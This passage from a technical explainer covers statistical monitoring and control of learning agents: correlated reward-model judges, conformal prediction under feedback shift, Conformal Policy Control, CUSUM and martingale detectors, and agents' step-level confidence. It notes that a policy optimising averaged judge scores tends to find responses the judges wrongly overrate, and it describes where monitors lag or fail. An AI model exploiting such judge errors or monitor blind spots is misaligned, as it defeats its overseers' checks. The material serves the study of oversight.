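where disagreement is the average squared distance from the mean score. The shared error does not appear in the second formula. With four judges, a shared variance of 1 and an individual variance of 0.1, the disagreement is 0.075 and the error variance is 1.025. If the shared variance is 0 and the individual variance is 1, the disagreement is ten times as large, at 0.75, but the error variance is only 0.25. The panel that disagrees more is much more accurate.

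No statistic computed from the scores can recover the error that the judges share, because raising the assumed true quality of some responses and lowering every judge's error on them by the same amount leaves all the scores unchanged. Afrin and Shihab conclude that measuring the shared error requires an outside source of truth or an additional assumption. Averaging the scores does not remove this error, so a policy that searches for high average scores will tend to find responses on which it is large and positive.

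Adding more judges of the same kind brings little benefit. If the average correlation between their errors is ρ, then J judges are worth

J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

independent ones. In an audit of language reward models, four judges were worth about 1.5. That corresponds to a correlation of about 0.56, at which even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only 1.8. The true figures may be somewhat better, because the audit measured errors against another learned judge, whose own mistakes look like errors that all four share.

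At the refund desk, a supervisor is the outside source of truth. If supervisors checked 300 random claims on which the ensemble agreed and found no mistakes, the shop could be 95% confident that the ensemble is wrong on fewer than about 1% of such claims, at least until the next policy update.

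## Conformal prediction when the agent changes its own data

When supervisors check a few hundred of the label model's decisions, the shop learns how often the model errs on similar claims. Conformal prediction uses these checks to give each new case a set of plausible answers, with a stated chance that the set contains the correct one. It works with any model, even an inaccurate one. But it assumes that the new case is comparable to the checked ones, and an agent that learns tends to break this assumption.

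### From ranks to a prediction set

Suppose the label model predicts how many dollars a supervisor would refund. The shop sets aside 99 labelled claims that the model did not train on. For each one, the shop computes a score, here the absolute difference between the model's amount and the supervisor's. When a new claim arrives, the shop cannot compute its score until a supervisor has judged the claim.

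If the 100 claims are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, the new score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking (ignoring ties). It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest, which happens exactly when it is no larger than the 90th smallest of the 99 calibration scores. If this cut-off is $12 and the model predicts $150, the set runs from $138 to $162. In general, with n calibration scores and a permitted error rate of α, the cut-off is the score with rank (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up.

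A poor model produces wide sets because its calibration errors are large. But the method needs enough calibration cases. With eight cases and α = 10%, the rank is 8.1, which rounds up to 9. There is no ninth score, so the set has to include every possible amount.

Statisticians call this version split conformal prediction, because it divides the labelled data between training and calibration. The "full" version uses all the data for both purposes, but requires refitting the model for every candidate answer.

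The same ranking gives a conformal p-value:

p = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as large as the new score) / (n + 1).

If four of the 99 calibration scores are at least as large as the new one, p is 0.05. For exchangeable cases, the chance that p is at most α is no more than α. The prediction set contains every answer whose p-value is above α. The formula also works with scores that need no label, such as the Mahalanobis distance. The $900 laptop claim lies further out than all 99 calibration claims, so it gets the lowest possible p-value, 0.01. A shop that flags every claim with a p-value of 0.05 or less will flag at most 5% of normal claims on average. A monitor can also combine p-values over time to raise an alarm about a gradual shift.

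### An average over cases

*Conformal Prediction for the Design Problem* (Fannjiang, Bates and colleagues, 2022) points out that the 90% is an average over cases, not a probability for any particular input. Suppose 90% of claims come with a receipt, and the sets contain the right amount for 99% of those claims but only 9% of the rest. Overall coverage is 0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.09 = 90%, so the guarantee holds even though the sets are nearly useless for claims without a receipt.

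The guarantee also averages over possible calibration sets. With 99 scores, the cut-off's true coverage varies between calibration sets with a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points. An operator with only one calibration set may want a guarantee that holds for that set. Binny and Dixit (2025), in *Who Moved My Distribution?*, use a slightly stricter cut-off to provide this guarantee with a chosen confidence.

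### Weighting by the density ratio

Under covariate shift, the calibration claims still have the right labels, but the mix of claims is wrong. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, correct the mix with weights. The weight w(x) of a case is its density ratio, or how many times likelier it is under the new distribution than under the old one. Each calibration score then counts for a share

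w(xᵢ) / (w(x₁) + … + w(xₙ) + w(x))

of the total, where x is the new case. The new case has a share as well, w(x) divided by the same sum. Since its score is unknown, the method treats that score as infinite. The cut-off is the smallest score at which the accumulated shares reach 1 − α.

The table shows what happens with 99 calibration weights of 1 and α = 10%.

| Weight of the new case | Its share of the total | Cut-off |
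|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 90th smallest score |
| 5 | 0.05 | 94th smallest score |
| 11 | 0.10 | 99th smallest score |
| 50 | 0.34 | Infinite |

A weight of 5 makes the set somewhat wider. With a weight of 50, the new case takes 50/149 of the total weight, more than the 10% allowance. The 99 calibration scores together make up only 66%, so they can't reach the required 90% and the set includes every amount. The calibration data therefore can't limit the answer at the 90% level, which could be a reason for the operator to ask a supervisor for help. The result depends on the chosen level, and at α = 40% the same claim would get a finite set.

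For a laptop claim, the ratio is infinite. The theorem assumes that the new distribution stays within the support of the old one, which excludes such cases. Treating the weight as infinite anyway gives the same uninformative set.

Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 measurements of noise from aircraft wings, with a target of 90%. Over 5,000 random splits, ordinary split conformal sets covered 90.2% of new cases from the same distribution. When they resampled the test data to create a shift, coverage fell to 82.2%. Weighting raised it to 90.8%, although coverage varied more between splits. Uneven weights reduce the effective sample size, commonly estimated as the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. For example, if 90 calibration cases have a weight of 0.5 and nine have a weight of 6, the effective sample size is about 28 rather than 99.

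The researchers knew the weights because they had created the shift. An operator usually has to estimate them. *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) notes that correct coverage requires the ratio to be known exactly or approximated well, which is hardest where data are missing. Suppose a kind of claim makes up 1% of new claims and none of the 10,000 labelled ones. As calculated earlier, its old share is then probably below 0.03%, so the ratio of new share to old is at least about 33 and may be infinite. An estimator that smooths over the gap might return 5, and the operator would get a finite set and no warning. The infinite set is a good alarm in theory, but it depends on an accurate estimate of the ratio where the data are too thin to provide one.

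The weights also depend on the kind of shift. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) attributes a separate weighting for label shift to Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021). In label shift, the mix of correct answers changes, but each answer still goes with the same kinds of input. A rise in fraud could be label shift, but it would be impossible to tell it from covariate shift using the photographs in the earlier example. When the shop shortens its return window, every weight stays at 1, so the cut-off doesn't change even though coverage falls.

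### When the model picks the next case

In the cases so far, the new distribution did not depend on the labelled data. *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (2024) states that under standard covariate shift, the test distribution is fixed in advance and cannot change with the data drawn. A learning agent's distribution does change with the data, because the data determine its policy.

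Fannjiang and colleagues call this feedback covariate shift. They define it in three steps:

1. Labelled cases come independently from one distribution.
2. Those cases determine a new distribution of inputs, through any procedure that ignores their order.
3. The next input comes from the new distribution, and its label follows the same rule as before.

The main example is protein design. An engineer measures some proteins, trains a model to predict their quality, and then makes the protein the model rates highest. Suppose there are 100 candidate designs, all equally good, and the model's errors are independent and follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. For a random design, the interval of the prediction plus or minus 1.64 contains the true quality 90% of the time. For the design with the highest prediction, the interval contains the true quality only if all 100 errors are below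 1.64, which has a probability of 0.95^100, or about 0.6%. An agent trained against a reward model is in much the same position as the engineer.

Fannjiang and colleagues fix this by letting the weights depend on the data. For each labelled case, they calculate how likely the design procedure would have been to propose that case if it had been missing from the training data and the new case, with some candidate label, had been there instead. They divide this by the case's original density to get its weight. They prove that the resulting sets have the stated coverage for any model and any number of cases. The method can require a lot of computation, since a direct implementation with 99 labelled cases and 200 candidate labels reruns the procedure almost 20,000 times.

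This covers one round of feedback, but an agent goes through many. *Conformal Validity Guarantees* extends the weights to data from any distribution by adding up the probabilities of every order in which the cases could have arrived. Twenty cases have about 2.4 billion billion orders, so in practice we have to approximate the weights.

All these sets are harder to use for controlling an agent than for describing its errors, because their guarantee assumes that the policy was chosen by some fixed procedure. If the operator compares the sets for several policies and picks the policy that looks safest, the comparison favours policies whose risk the data happen to understate, and the guarantee no longer applies.

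### Conformal Policy Control

Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, make the choice of policy part of the calibration. They start from the observation that an agent doesn't know how the world will respond to an action, but its developers can compute how probable the action is under the old policy and under the new one. For actions, then, nobody has to estimate the density ratio. The method works as follows:

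1. Start with a safe policy π₀, whose average loss is already within the limit α. At the refund desk, the loss could be 1 for a wrongful payment and 0 otherwise.
2. Run the safe policy and record its actions and losses. Use some of the records to train a new policy π, by any method, and keep the rest for calibration.
3. For a number β, define a compromise policy that takes action a in situation x with a probability proportional to min(π(a|x), β π₀(a|x)).
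4. Raise β from a very low value. At each value, reweight the calibration losses to estimate the average loss of the compromise, and add one imaginary case with the largest weight and the worst possible loss. Stop when the estimate exceeds α and keep the last β that passed.
5. Act by rejection sampling. Draw an action from the new policy, accept it with probability min(1, β π₀(a|x) / π(a|x)), and draw again after a rejection.

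Suppose that for one kind of claim, the safe policy pays 10% of the time, refuses 30% and asks for evidence 60%. The newly trained policy pays 80%, refuses 10% and asks for evidence 10%. In 100 calibration records from the safe policy, two of the ten payments were wrong.

| β | Pay | Refuse | Ask | Estimated average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/6 | 10% | 30% | 60% | 3.0% |
| 1/2 | 20% | 40% | 40% | 5.9% |
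| 1 | 33% | 33% | 33% | 9.7% |
| 2 | 50% | 25% | 25% | 14.3% |
| 8 | 80% | 10% | 10% | 22.2% |

The compromise is the safe policy at β = 1/6 and the new policy at β = 8. At β = 1, all three capped values are 0.1, and rescaling makes each action equally likely. Payments are then 3.33 times as common as in the records, so the two wrongful payments count for 6.67 and the imaginary case for 3.33. The estimate is 10 / 103.33 = 9.7%. If the limit is 10%, the search over these five values stops at β = 2 and keeps β = 1. When the agent acts, it accepts one in eight of the payments the new policy proposes and all other actions, so each decision takes about 3.3 draws.

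If the safe policy never takes an action, the cap is zero for every β, so the compromise policy never takes it either. The formal theorem excludes this case by requiring both policies to give every relevant action nonzero probability.

The guarantee is that the average loss is at most

α + max(α, B − α) ε,

where B is the largest possible loss. The last factor, ε, measures how sensitive the choice of β is to the data. It is the average relative change in β when one calibration case replaces another. With α = 0.1, B = 1 and ε = 0.05, the limit is 14.5% and not 10%. The guarantee also assumes exact weights, which require the sum over all orders. The practical algorithm treats past data as independent draws from a mixture of the past policies, and estimates the largest weight from a sample.

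A more serious restriction for the refund desk is that the environment must be stationary, which here means that the mix of situations the agent faces stays the same. The weights contain only the probabilities of actions, so if customers hear that the shop pays and send in more dubious claims, neither the ratio for a payment nor the estimated loss changes. Prinster and colleagues say that the operator may then have to recalibrate or tolerate some excess risk. Any errors in judging the losses also carry over into the guarantee, as they do in Chittepu and colleagues' method.

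### Three experiments

In their first experiment, Prinster and colleagues tested the theory behind the method without a changing policy. They used answers to medical questions from GPT-3.5-Turbo, an older language model. Another model had split the answers into separate claims. The system dropped claims below a confidence threshold, and the loss was the share of the remaining claims that were false. Raising the threshold can increase this loss. If one of ten claims is false and a higher threshold removes five true ones, the share of false claims rises from 10% to 20%. Earlier conformal methods needed a loss that only falls as the threshold rises. The new version kept the average loss at or below each of 20 targets between 0.5% and 10%, and retained at least as many true claims as the alternatives.

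The next test was the first to use Conformal Policy Control itself. It covered active learning, where a model chooses which data to learn from, and used datasets on robot arms, wing noise and medical spending. The learner tended to choose the records it was most uncertain about, which were often "infeasible" under a constraint the researchers had constructed. The method kept the rate of infeasible choices at the 20% target while prediction error fell. In some cases the error was lower than without any control, perhaps because the learner avoided noisy records.

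The hardest task was to design sequences of 32 symbols, a synthetic stand-in for designing proteins. A language model of 14 million parameters proposed sequences and learned from their scores over several rounds. Without control, more than 80% of its proposals soon broke the rules for a valid sequence. The method kept this rate near the chosen limit, and limits above 60% gave slightly better final designs than no control. A limit of 60% is fine when a failure wastes only one test, but results at that limit are little evidence of how the method would perform where only rare failures are acceptable. In both tests with a changing policy, the researchers could look up whether each choice was valid, so the loss contained no labelling errors.

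### From an average to a high probability

Policies can vary widely in loss even when their average loss is 10%. If half of all possible calibration sets lead to a policy with a 2% loss and the other half to one with an 18% loss, the average meets a 10% limit, but an operator has a one in two chance of deploying the bad policy. Guo, Prinster and colleagues (2026), in *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning*, aim for a policy whose risk exceeds α with probability at most δ.

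They also replace the approximate weights. Their method makes a table with one row per policy and one column per case. Each entry is the probability that the row's policy would have taken the action recorded in the column's case. The method rescales the rows and columns until each sums to 1, then uses the last row as the weights. This keeps the requirement that every case occupies exactly one place in the sequence, without going through all the orders.

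Because the method chooses among candidate policies, it estimates how far it might have understated the risk of any of them. It multiplies each case's contribution to the error by a random number, records the largest error over all candidates, and repeats this many times. If δ is 10%, the safety margin is the 90th percentile of those errors. A candidate is eligible only if its estimated risk plus this margin is below α. If none is eligible, the agent uses a known safe policy.

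Guo and colleagues ran the method on a simulated breast cancer diagnosis task, with a 4% limit on missed cancers, and on an investment selection task, with a 10% limit on picking the worst option. They started with only 50 and 300 cases, respectively, and updated the policy every round. The method had the lowest risk of those compared and met the limit as often as intended. A third task, with safety questions for a language model, used a fixed series of model versions, so it tested policy changes but not feedback.

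The stronger guarantee is only asymptotic. The probability of exceeding the limit approaches δ or less as the number of rounds grows, but no bound applies after any particular number of rounds. Conformal Policy Control's guarantee holds for finite samples, but only on average. So neither method gives a formal high-probability guarantee for the first few updates. Both also assume that the mix of situations is stable.

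### When others react to the policy

Other people and machines often respond to what an agent does, and their responses change the mix of situations it faces. Binny and Dixit study vehicles that predict each other's paths and keep a safety margin around each prediction. Calibrating the margin changes how a vehicle drives. The other vehicles then adjust, so the calibration data no longer describe their behavior.

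They solve this by repeating the calibration until the margin stops changing. In each round, the vehicle drives with the current margin, collects new data, recalibrates and moves most of the way to the new margin. They prove that this converges if the sensitivity of the margin to the others' behaviour, multiplied by the sensitivity of that behaviour to the margin, is below 1. If a margin 1 metre too wide leads to a new one half a metre too wide, the error halves each round. If it leads to one 1.5 metres too wide, the error grows.

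In simulations with three vehicles that all used such margins, the target was for at most 10% of true positions to fall outside the predicted region. With a single calibration, 40.4% did. Repeated calibration reduced this to 11.0%, and also retraining the predictor each round reduced it to 7.1%. In a simulation with two vehicles and a target of 15%, only 0.3% of positions fell outside with a single calibration, but the vehicle made long detours or got stuck. It reached its goal in 90.5% of runs, compared with 96.5% under repeated calibration. An outdated calibration can therefore make the margins too small or too large. Repeated calibration may also fail to converge. In the three-vehicle case without retraining, the margins began to change again when the researchers ran more rounds.

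The guarantee here applies to the final, stable margin, but the vehicle has to drive with earlier margins to reach it. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how badly an intermediate step can go. The controller's model has the effect of the controller's action backwards, but the old policy happens to be safe every time. Calibration measures the size of the model's error but not its direction. To add a margin for that error, the new policy pushes harder in the direction the model treats as safe, and it leaves the safe region every time.

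They therefore limit how much each update can change the error. If r is the current margin, q the newly calibrated one and κ the most that the error can grow per unit of change in the margin, the next margin r′ must satisfy

r′ ≥ q + κ |r′ − r|.

With r = 1 and q = 1.2, the smallest valid margin is 1.4 if κ is 0.5, and 3.0 if κ is 0.9. With such a margin, every update has its own guarantee, not just the last one. But κ depends on how strongly the unknown system reacts to its controls, and the proven bound on κ grows exponentially with trajectory length. An engineer may be able to supply a usable figure for a robot arm moving for a few seconds, but it is hard to see how anyone could get one for customers at a refund desk.

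### Correcting the cut-off after each error

Adaptive conformal inference, which Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès proposed in 2021, needs neither density ratios nor a model of how others react. It adjusts the sets after seeing whether they were right. A simple rule of this kind keeps a working error rate aₜ, builds each set as if that were the permitted rate, and then updates it:

aₜ₊₁ = aₜ + γ(α − errₜ),

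where errₜ is 1 if the set missed the correct answer and 0 if it did not, and γ is a small step size. After a miss, the working rate falls and the sets become wider. Adding up T updates gives

average error = α + (a₁ − a_T₊₁) / (γT).

The working rate can't drift far outside the range from 0 to 1, because below 0 the sets include everything and never miss, and above 1 they are empty and always miss. The last term therefore shrinks as T grows, and the long-run error approaches α even if an adversary picks the data. With α = 0.1, γ = 0.01 and a starting rate of 0.1, the average error over 10,000 steps is within 1 percentage point of the target.

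This does not protect the next step. Suppose laptop claims begin to arrive when the working rate is 0.1, and no finite set contains the right amount. Each miss lowers the rate by 0.009. With 99 calibration scores, the set becomes infinite only after 11 misses, by which time the shop may have paid out $9,900. Weighted conformal prediction with the correct ratio would have returned an infinite set for the first laptop. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues remark that adaptive methods generally fail to give probabilistic guarantees for control. In Guo and colleagues' cancer task, a baseline built on adaptive conformal inference needed more data than their method to get below the limit.

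The rule also requires checking after every step whether the set contained the correct answer. This is easy in forecasting, where the true value soon becomes known anyway, but at the refund desk a supervisor would have to judge every claim.

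## Detection along a trajectory

A sequence of decisions can be unfamiliar even when each step looks ordinary, as with the twenty kettle claims that shared an address. Small changes in policy also compound over a trajectory. The probability of a trajectory is the product of one factor for each action the agent chooses and one for each response from the environment. If only the policy changes, the environment's factors cancel, so the density ratio of the trajectory is the product of the ratios of its actions. If each action's ratio is 1.1, the trajectory's ratio after 100 steps is 1.1^100, or about 13,800.

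Most trajectories do not get that far. Suppose the old policy pays half of a certain kind of claim and refuses the rest, and the new policy pays 55%. Each payment has a ratio of 1.1 and each refusal 0.9, so the product reaches 13,800 after 100 decisions only if all of them are payments. In a typical run of the new policy, payments and refusals nearly cancel, and the product is about 1.65 after 100 decisions and 150 after 1,000. A guarantee that has to cover every possible trajectory therefore weakens quickly, even though a monitor gains evidence slowly.

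### Errors that compound

An agent that copies demonstrations can leave the support without any change in its policy. Suppose it makes an error with probability ε at each step, and its first error takes it to situations that no demonstration covers, where it does everything wrong until the run ends. With ε = 0.1%, it gets an average of 0.055 steps wrong in a run of 10 steps and 4.9 in a run of 100. The longer run has 89 times as many wrong steps on average because it has more chances for a first error and more steps left after it.

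Ross and Bagnell proved in 2010 that the loss over H steps is at most on the order of εH². *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) shows that no algorithm can avoid this quadratic growth without further assumptions, even if it can ask the expert for the right action while learning. Knowing exactly how the environment responds to each action reduces the growth to H^(3/2), according to *Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally* (2021). *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that errors can grow exponentially with H when actions are continuous, as in steering, and adds that longer demonstrations do not help.

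One remedy is to collect labels in the states the agent reaches. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010) introduced DAgger, which lets the learner act, asks the expert what to do in the states it reached, and retrains on all the labels collected. DAgger beat earlier methods at a 3D racing game and at Super Mario Bros. It works best where the expert can still recover from the learner's mistake, which is impossible in the worst cases in the 2020 proof.

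A monitor is also most valuable around the first error. If it handed the run to a person within two steps of that error, the average loss in the 100-step example would fall from 4.9 steps to about 0.2.

### Testing at every step

Testing each step is a direct way to catch the first error, but false alarms accumulate, as they do with a test after every policy update. If each step has a 1% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one in 200 independent steps is 1 − 0.99^200, or 87%. To keep the total below 5%, the operator could allow only a 0.025% chance per step, and a conformal p-value can't be that small with fewer than 3,999 calibration cases. Such a strict test also misses a long series of mildly unusual steps, none of which would raise an alarm by itself.

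Sequential tests accumulate evidence as data arrive. *DEEDEE* (Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues, 2025) describes Abraham Wald's version as an online extension of ordinary hypothesis testing. Wald's test multiplies the density ratios of successive observations. It concludes that a change has occurred if the product rises above an upper limit, concludes that none has if the product falls below a lower limit, and otherwise continues. For a policy that pays 55% of claims instead of 50%, with a 5% chance of either error, the limits are about 19 and 1/19. Detecting the change takes about 530 decisions on average, even though the test uses the exact probabilities for both policies.

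Wald's test assumes that all the data come from one distribution or the other. The cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, which E. S. Page proposed in 1954, is designed for a change that begins partway through. It keeps a running total

g_t = max(0, g_{t−1} + e_t − ν − k),

where e_t is the score at step t, ν is the average score on normal data and k is a small allowance for noise. The total returns to zero whenever the data look normal, so a long quiet period can't hide a later change. Suppose ν is 1, k is 0.5 and the alarm threshold is 3. Eight refund claims with scores of 1.2, 0.7, 2.1, 1.9, 2.3, 1.8, 2.2 and 2.0 give totals of 0, 0, 0.6, 1.0, 1.8, 2.1, 2.8 and 3.3. The eighth claim raises the alarm, although a test on single claims with a threshold of 2.5 would have accepted them all.

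### Betting against "no change"

A test martingale also accumulates evidence, and it limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm. Imagine a gambler who starts with $1 and bets on the conformal p-value of each new case. If nothing has changed, the p-values are independent and equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. At each step, the gambler multiplies her wealth by

h(p) = 1 + ε(p − 0.5),

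where she chooses ε as −1, 0 or 1 before she sees p. Choosing −1 is a bet on small p-values, which indicate unusual cases. A p-value of 0.05 then multiplies her wealth by 1.45, and one of 0.9 multiplies it by 0.6. The average of h over all p-values is 1, so the game is fair and she can't expect to get richer unless something has changed.

Ville's inequality turns this into a limit on false alarms:

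P(wealth ever reaches c) ≤ 1/c.

To see why, suppose the gambler stops as soon as she has c dollars. No stopping rule makes a fair game profitable, so her expected wealth is still at most $1. If she reaches c with probability q, her expected wealth is at least qc, so q can't exceed 1/c. An alarm at $100 therefore has at most a 1% chance of ever going off falsely, even if the operator checks after every step and uses the data to decide when to stop.

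This protection delays the alarm. With this betting rule, wealth grows by at most half at each step, so it takes at least 12 cases to reach the $100 alarm level. If all of them were laptop claims, the shop could have paid out $10,800 by then. A martingale can detect a lasting change, but the shop still needs a score for single claims to stop the first payment.

Over a long deployment, the operator may prefer to accept occasional false alarms in exchange for detecting changes sooner. The Shiryaev–Roberts procedure works as if a new gambler joined with $1 at every step, and raises an alarm when the gamblers' combined wealth reaches c. If nothing changes, the average wait for a false alarm is at least c steps.

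### Adapt or raise an alarm

An ordinary martingale of this kind reacts to any lasting change, including harmless ones. In *WATCH*, Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025) try to separate the shifts a model can adapt to from those that call for an alarm. They run two martingales side by side. One uses only the inputs, scored by their distance to their nearest neighbours. The other uses the model's errors, so it needs the correct answer soon after each prediction.

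When the input martingale passes a set level, WATCH trains a classifier to separate old inputs from new ones, converts the classifier's output into density ratios, and uses them to reweight the calibration cases, as in weighted conformal prediction. If the reweighted old errors match the new ones, the p-values stay evenly spread and the second martingale does not grow. If it does grow, either the correct answers have changed or the reweighting has failed, and comparing the two martingales gives some evidence of which.

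| Input martingale | Error martingale | Diagnosis | Example at the refund desk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detects a shift | No alarm | Mild covariate shift | More claims between $150 and $200 |
| Detects a shift | Alarm | Covariate shift too extreme to adapt to | Laptop claims |
| Detects nothing | Alarm | Concept shift | Shorter return window |

Reweighting can't help with laptop claims, because no old claim resembles them. WATCH raises the alarm sooner in such cases by lowering the p-value of a new case when that case takes so much of the total weight that its prediction set would include every answer. The diagnosis is less reliable when two things change together. If the shop introduced laptops and shortened its return window in the same week, the table would indicate extreme covariate shift, and the shorter window could go unnoticed.

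Prinster and colleagues first tested a harmless shift. Their model predicted medical spending for 3,000 people, one at a time, and after the 500th the sample shifted towards younger, better-educated patients. The ordinary martingale raised an alarm even though the model's prediction intervals covered more cases than before. WATCH narrowed the intervals, kept coverage near its 90% target and raised no alarm. On CIFAR-10 photographs, WATCH adapted to a slight change in brightness and raised an alarm when the change was severe. Across many kinds of mild image corruption, it raised about a third as many unnecessary alarms as the ordinary martingale, but missed slightly more of the shifts.

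They then changed the correct answers in three datasets, on medical spending, bike rentals and superconductors. WATCH took an average of 116, 190 and 173 cases to detect the change when the chance of ever raising a false alarm was held to 1%. Ordinary martingales were just as fast, so the benefit of WATCH is fewer unnecessary alarms. A method by Podkopaev and Ramdas that tracks the model's error rate directly took between 475 and 813 cases. WATCH's advantage over this method was much smaller when both were set to an average of 20,000 cases between false alarms. WATCH then took 102, 156 and 143 cases, and the other method took 111, 154 and 193.

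An alarm may also mean only that the classifier was too simple. In one synthetic example, WATCH raised an alarm because a linear classifier could not separate old inputs from new ones. With a small neural network instead, it adapted to the same shift without raising an alarm.

None of these tests involved an agent, and the theory fits agents poorly. A correction to the paper added the condition that each new case may depend on which cases came before it, but not on their order. Without this condition, the p-values can be dependent. In a counterexample with three yes-or-no observations, a gambler can expect to gain 8.3% even though the assumed distribution is correct, so Ville's limit does not hold. An agent that trains on its recent experience will often break the condition, because the same cases in a different order usually produce a different policy. The version used in the experiments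 also keeps one fixed calibration set once it starts adapting, and its guarantee then holds only if that set exactly matches the true distribution of errors.

### Faults in a moon lander

Steps within a run change as it goes on, even when nothing is wrong. For example, a lander moves differently near the ground than it does high above it. A detector can therefore appear skilful when it has only learned to tell late steps from early ones.

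The *OOD-RL-Bench* tests by Mittag and colleagues show how much the time step alone can raise a detector's apparent performance. The researchers trained one policy to land a simulated craft reliably and kept it fixed. They fitted eight detectors to 30 normal runs of up to 500 steps, then tested them on 20 runs for each of nine faults, which always began at step 166. One detector, which measures how quickly similar trajectories move apart, had an AUROC of 0.901 for scoring steps after the fault above steps before it. It still reached 0.812 on normal runs labelled as if a fault had begun. When the researchers instead compared each faulty step with the same-numbered step of a normal run, its AUROC fell to 0.539.

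All the other results use this fairer comparison. For each fault, the table gives the detector with the highest AUROC, the share of normal steps it flags when its threshold is set to catch 95% of faulty steps, and its average detection delay, in steps, at its own alarm threshold. "Window statistics" summarise recent steps, "density" estimates how common a state is, and the "dynamics ensemble" predicts the next state from the current state and action and scores the error.

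| Fault | Best detector | AUROC | Normal steps flagged | Delay (limit 334) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy sensors | Window statistics | 0.999 | 0% | 0.1 |
| Sensor readings drop to zero | Window statistics | 0.998 | 0% | 0.9 |
| Readings shuffled over time | Window statistics | 0.999 | 0% | 0 |
| Sudden jump in all readings | Density | 0.997 | 0.6% | 0 |
| Stuck engine | Density | 0.919 | 51% | 45 |
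| Every movement enlarged | Dynamics ensemble | 0.927 | 17% | 297 |
| Movements enlarged gradually | Dynamics ensemble | 0.869 | 49% | 326 |
| Readings arrive late | Dynamics ensemble | 0.697 | 85% | 323 |
| Movements enlarged only when the main engine fires | Dynamics ensemble | 0.636 | 88% | 334 |

Faults that visibly corrupt the readings are easy to detect, but delayed readings are hard to detect because each one is a normal state from an earlier moment. The last fault depends on the agent's own action, and the dynamics ensemble never raised an alarm for it before the end of a run. The ensemble ranked best on average but was also the slowest detector, because its alarm threshold was strict. A lower threshold would shorten the delay but cause more false alarms.

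Detection also depends on the size of the fault. The dynamics ensemble reached an AUROC of 0.927 when every movement was multiplied by 2.2, but only 0.608 when the factor was 1.15. A slow drift passes through such small changes first, so its early stages may be hard to detect.

The CUSUM detector did no better than chance on average (0.495), and the dynamics ensemble outperformed it on gradual drift, the kind of fault CUSUM should suit best. This is weak evidence against cumulative sums in general, because their performance depends on the scores being summed. The density detector succeeded with the stuck engine because the fault soon carries the craft into unusual states, but it does not identify the engine as the cause.

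Simple statistics may be enough to detect many injected faults. DEEDEE, a detector by Aljaafari and colleagues, replaces a set of 794 features per window with two: the average of recent values and the similarity of the latest value to the others. It needed about 600 times less computation and was about 5 percentage points more accurate than strong competing detectors on standard tests.

The ranking comes from runs of one policy in one simple environment, a lander with eight numbers per state and four possible actions. Mittag and colleagues present it as a demonstration of their benchmark, and it could change with camera images or a different policy. The detectors scored finished runs, so nobody tested what would happen if an alarm changed the agent's behaviour.

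### Confidence over many steps

A language-model agent can report its confidence at each step, which would make a convenient monitor. An agent is calibrated on steps if, for example, 80% of the steps to which it assigns 80% confidence succeed. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) shows that an agent can be calibrated on steps but not on whole tasks. Suppose a task requires two steps to succeed, and one flip of a fair coin decides both. If both steps succeed on heads, the task succeeds half the time. If the first succeeds on heads and the second on tails, the task always fails. Each step has a 50% chance of success in both cases, so an agent that reports 50% confidence at each step is calibrated on steps. Multiplying its answers gives the task a 25% chance of success, but the true chance is 50% in the first case and 0% in the second.

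For two steps with success probabilities p₁ and p₂ and correlation ρ, the chance that both succeed is

p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂)).

With p₁ = p₂ = 0.9 and ρ = 0.5, the chance that both steps succeed is 85.5%, compared with 81% for the simple product. Multiplication is correct if each factor is the chance that a step succeeds given that all earlier steps did. But fewer runs are available for estimating these chances at later steps. If a run that has not yet failed has a 2% chance of failing at each step, only 36% of runs are still free of failure after 50 steps.

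Lin and colleagues then asked agents at every step how likely they were to complete the whole task. They compared the answers with a baseline that predicts success from only the step number and the outcomes of earlier runs. The short task had 300 questions, each to be answered by searching for articles in at most six steps. The long task was a set of simulated household jobs, each with a limit of 50 steps. In the table, calibration error is the average gap between the predicted probability and the actual success rate.

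| Model and task | AUROC, stated confidence | AUROC, step number | Calibration error, stated confidence | Calibration error, step number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, questions | 0.591 | 0.562 | 0.125 | 0.046 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, household jobs | 0.533 | 0.755 | 0.209 | 0.021 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, household jobs | 0.293 | 0.768 | 0.650 | 0.009 |

On the questions, stated confidence ranked runs slightly better than the step number did, but the difference was not statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. On the household jobs, stated confidence did clearly worse. The step number is informative there because successful runs tend to finish early, while failing ones continue to the limit. Llama's AUROC was far below 0.5, so its runs were more likely to fail when it was more confident. On the same 300 questions, the confidence of a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro,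 ranked runs clearly better than the step number did, but its calibration error was 0.248. The 50-step results come only from the two small open-weight models and may not hold for the strongest current agents.

All four combinations of model and task became more overconfident late in a run. Over the first ten steps of the household tasks, Qwen's stated chance of success was 12 percentage points too low, and over the last ten it was 42 points too high. Averaging over all steps hides much of this because errors in opposite directions cancel. Confidence in individual steps was too low throughout the same runs, so a correction for one kind of confidence would not work for the other.

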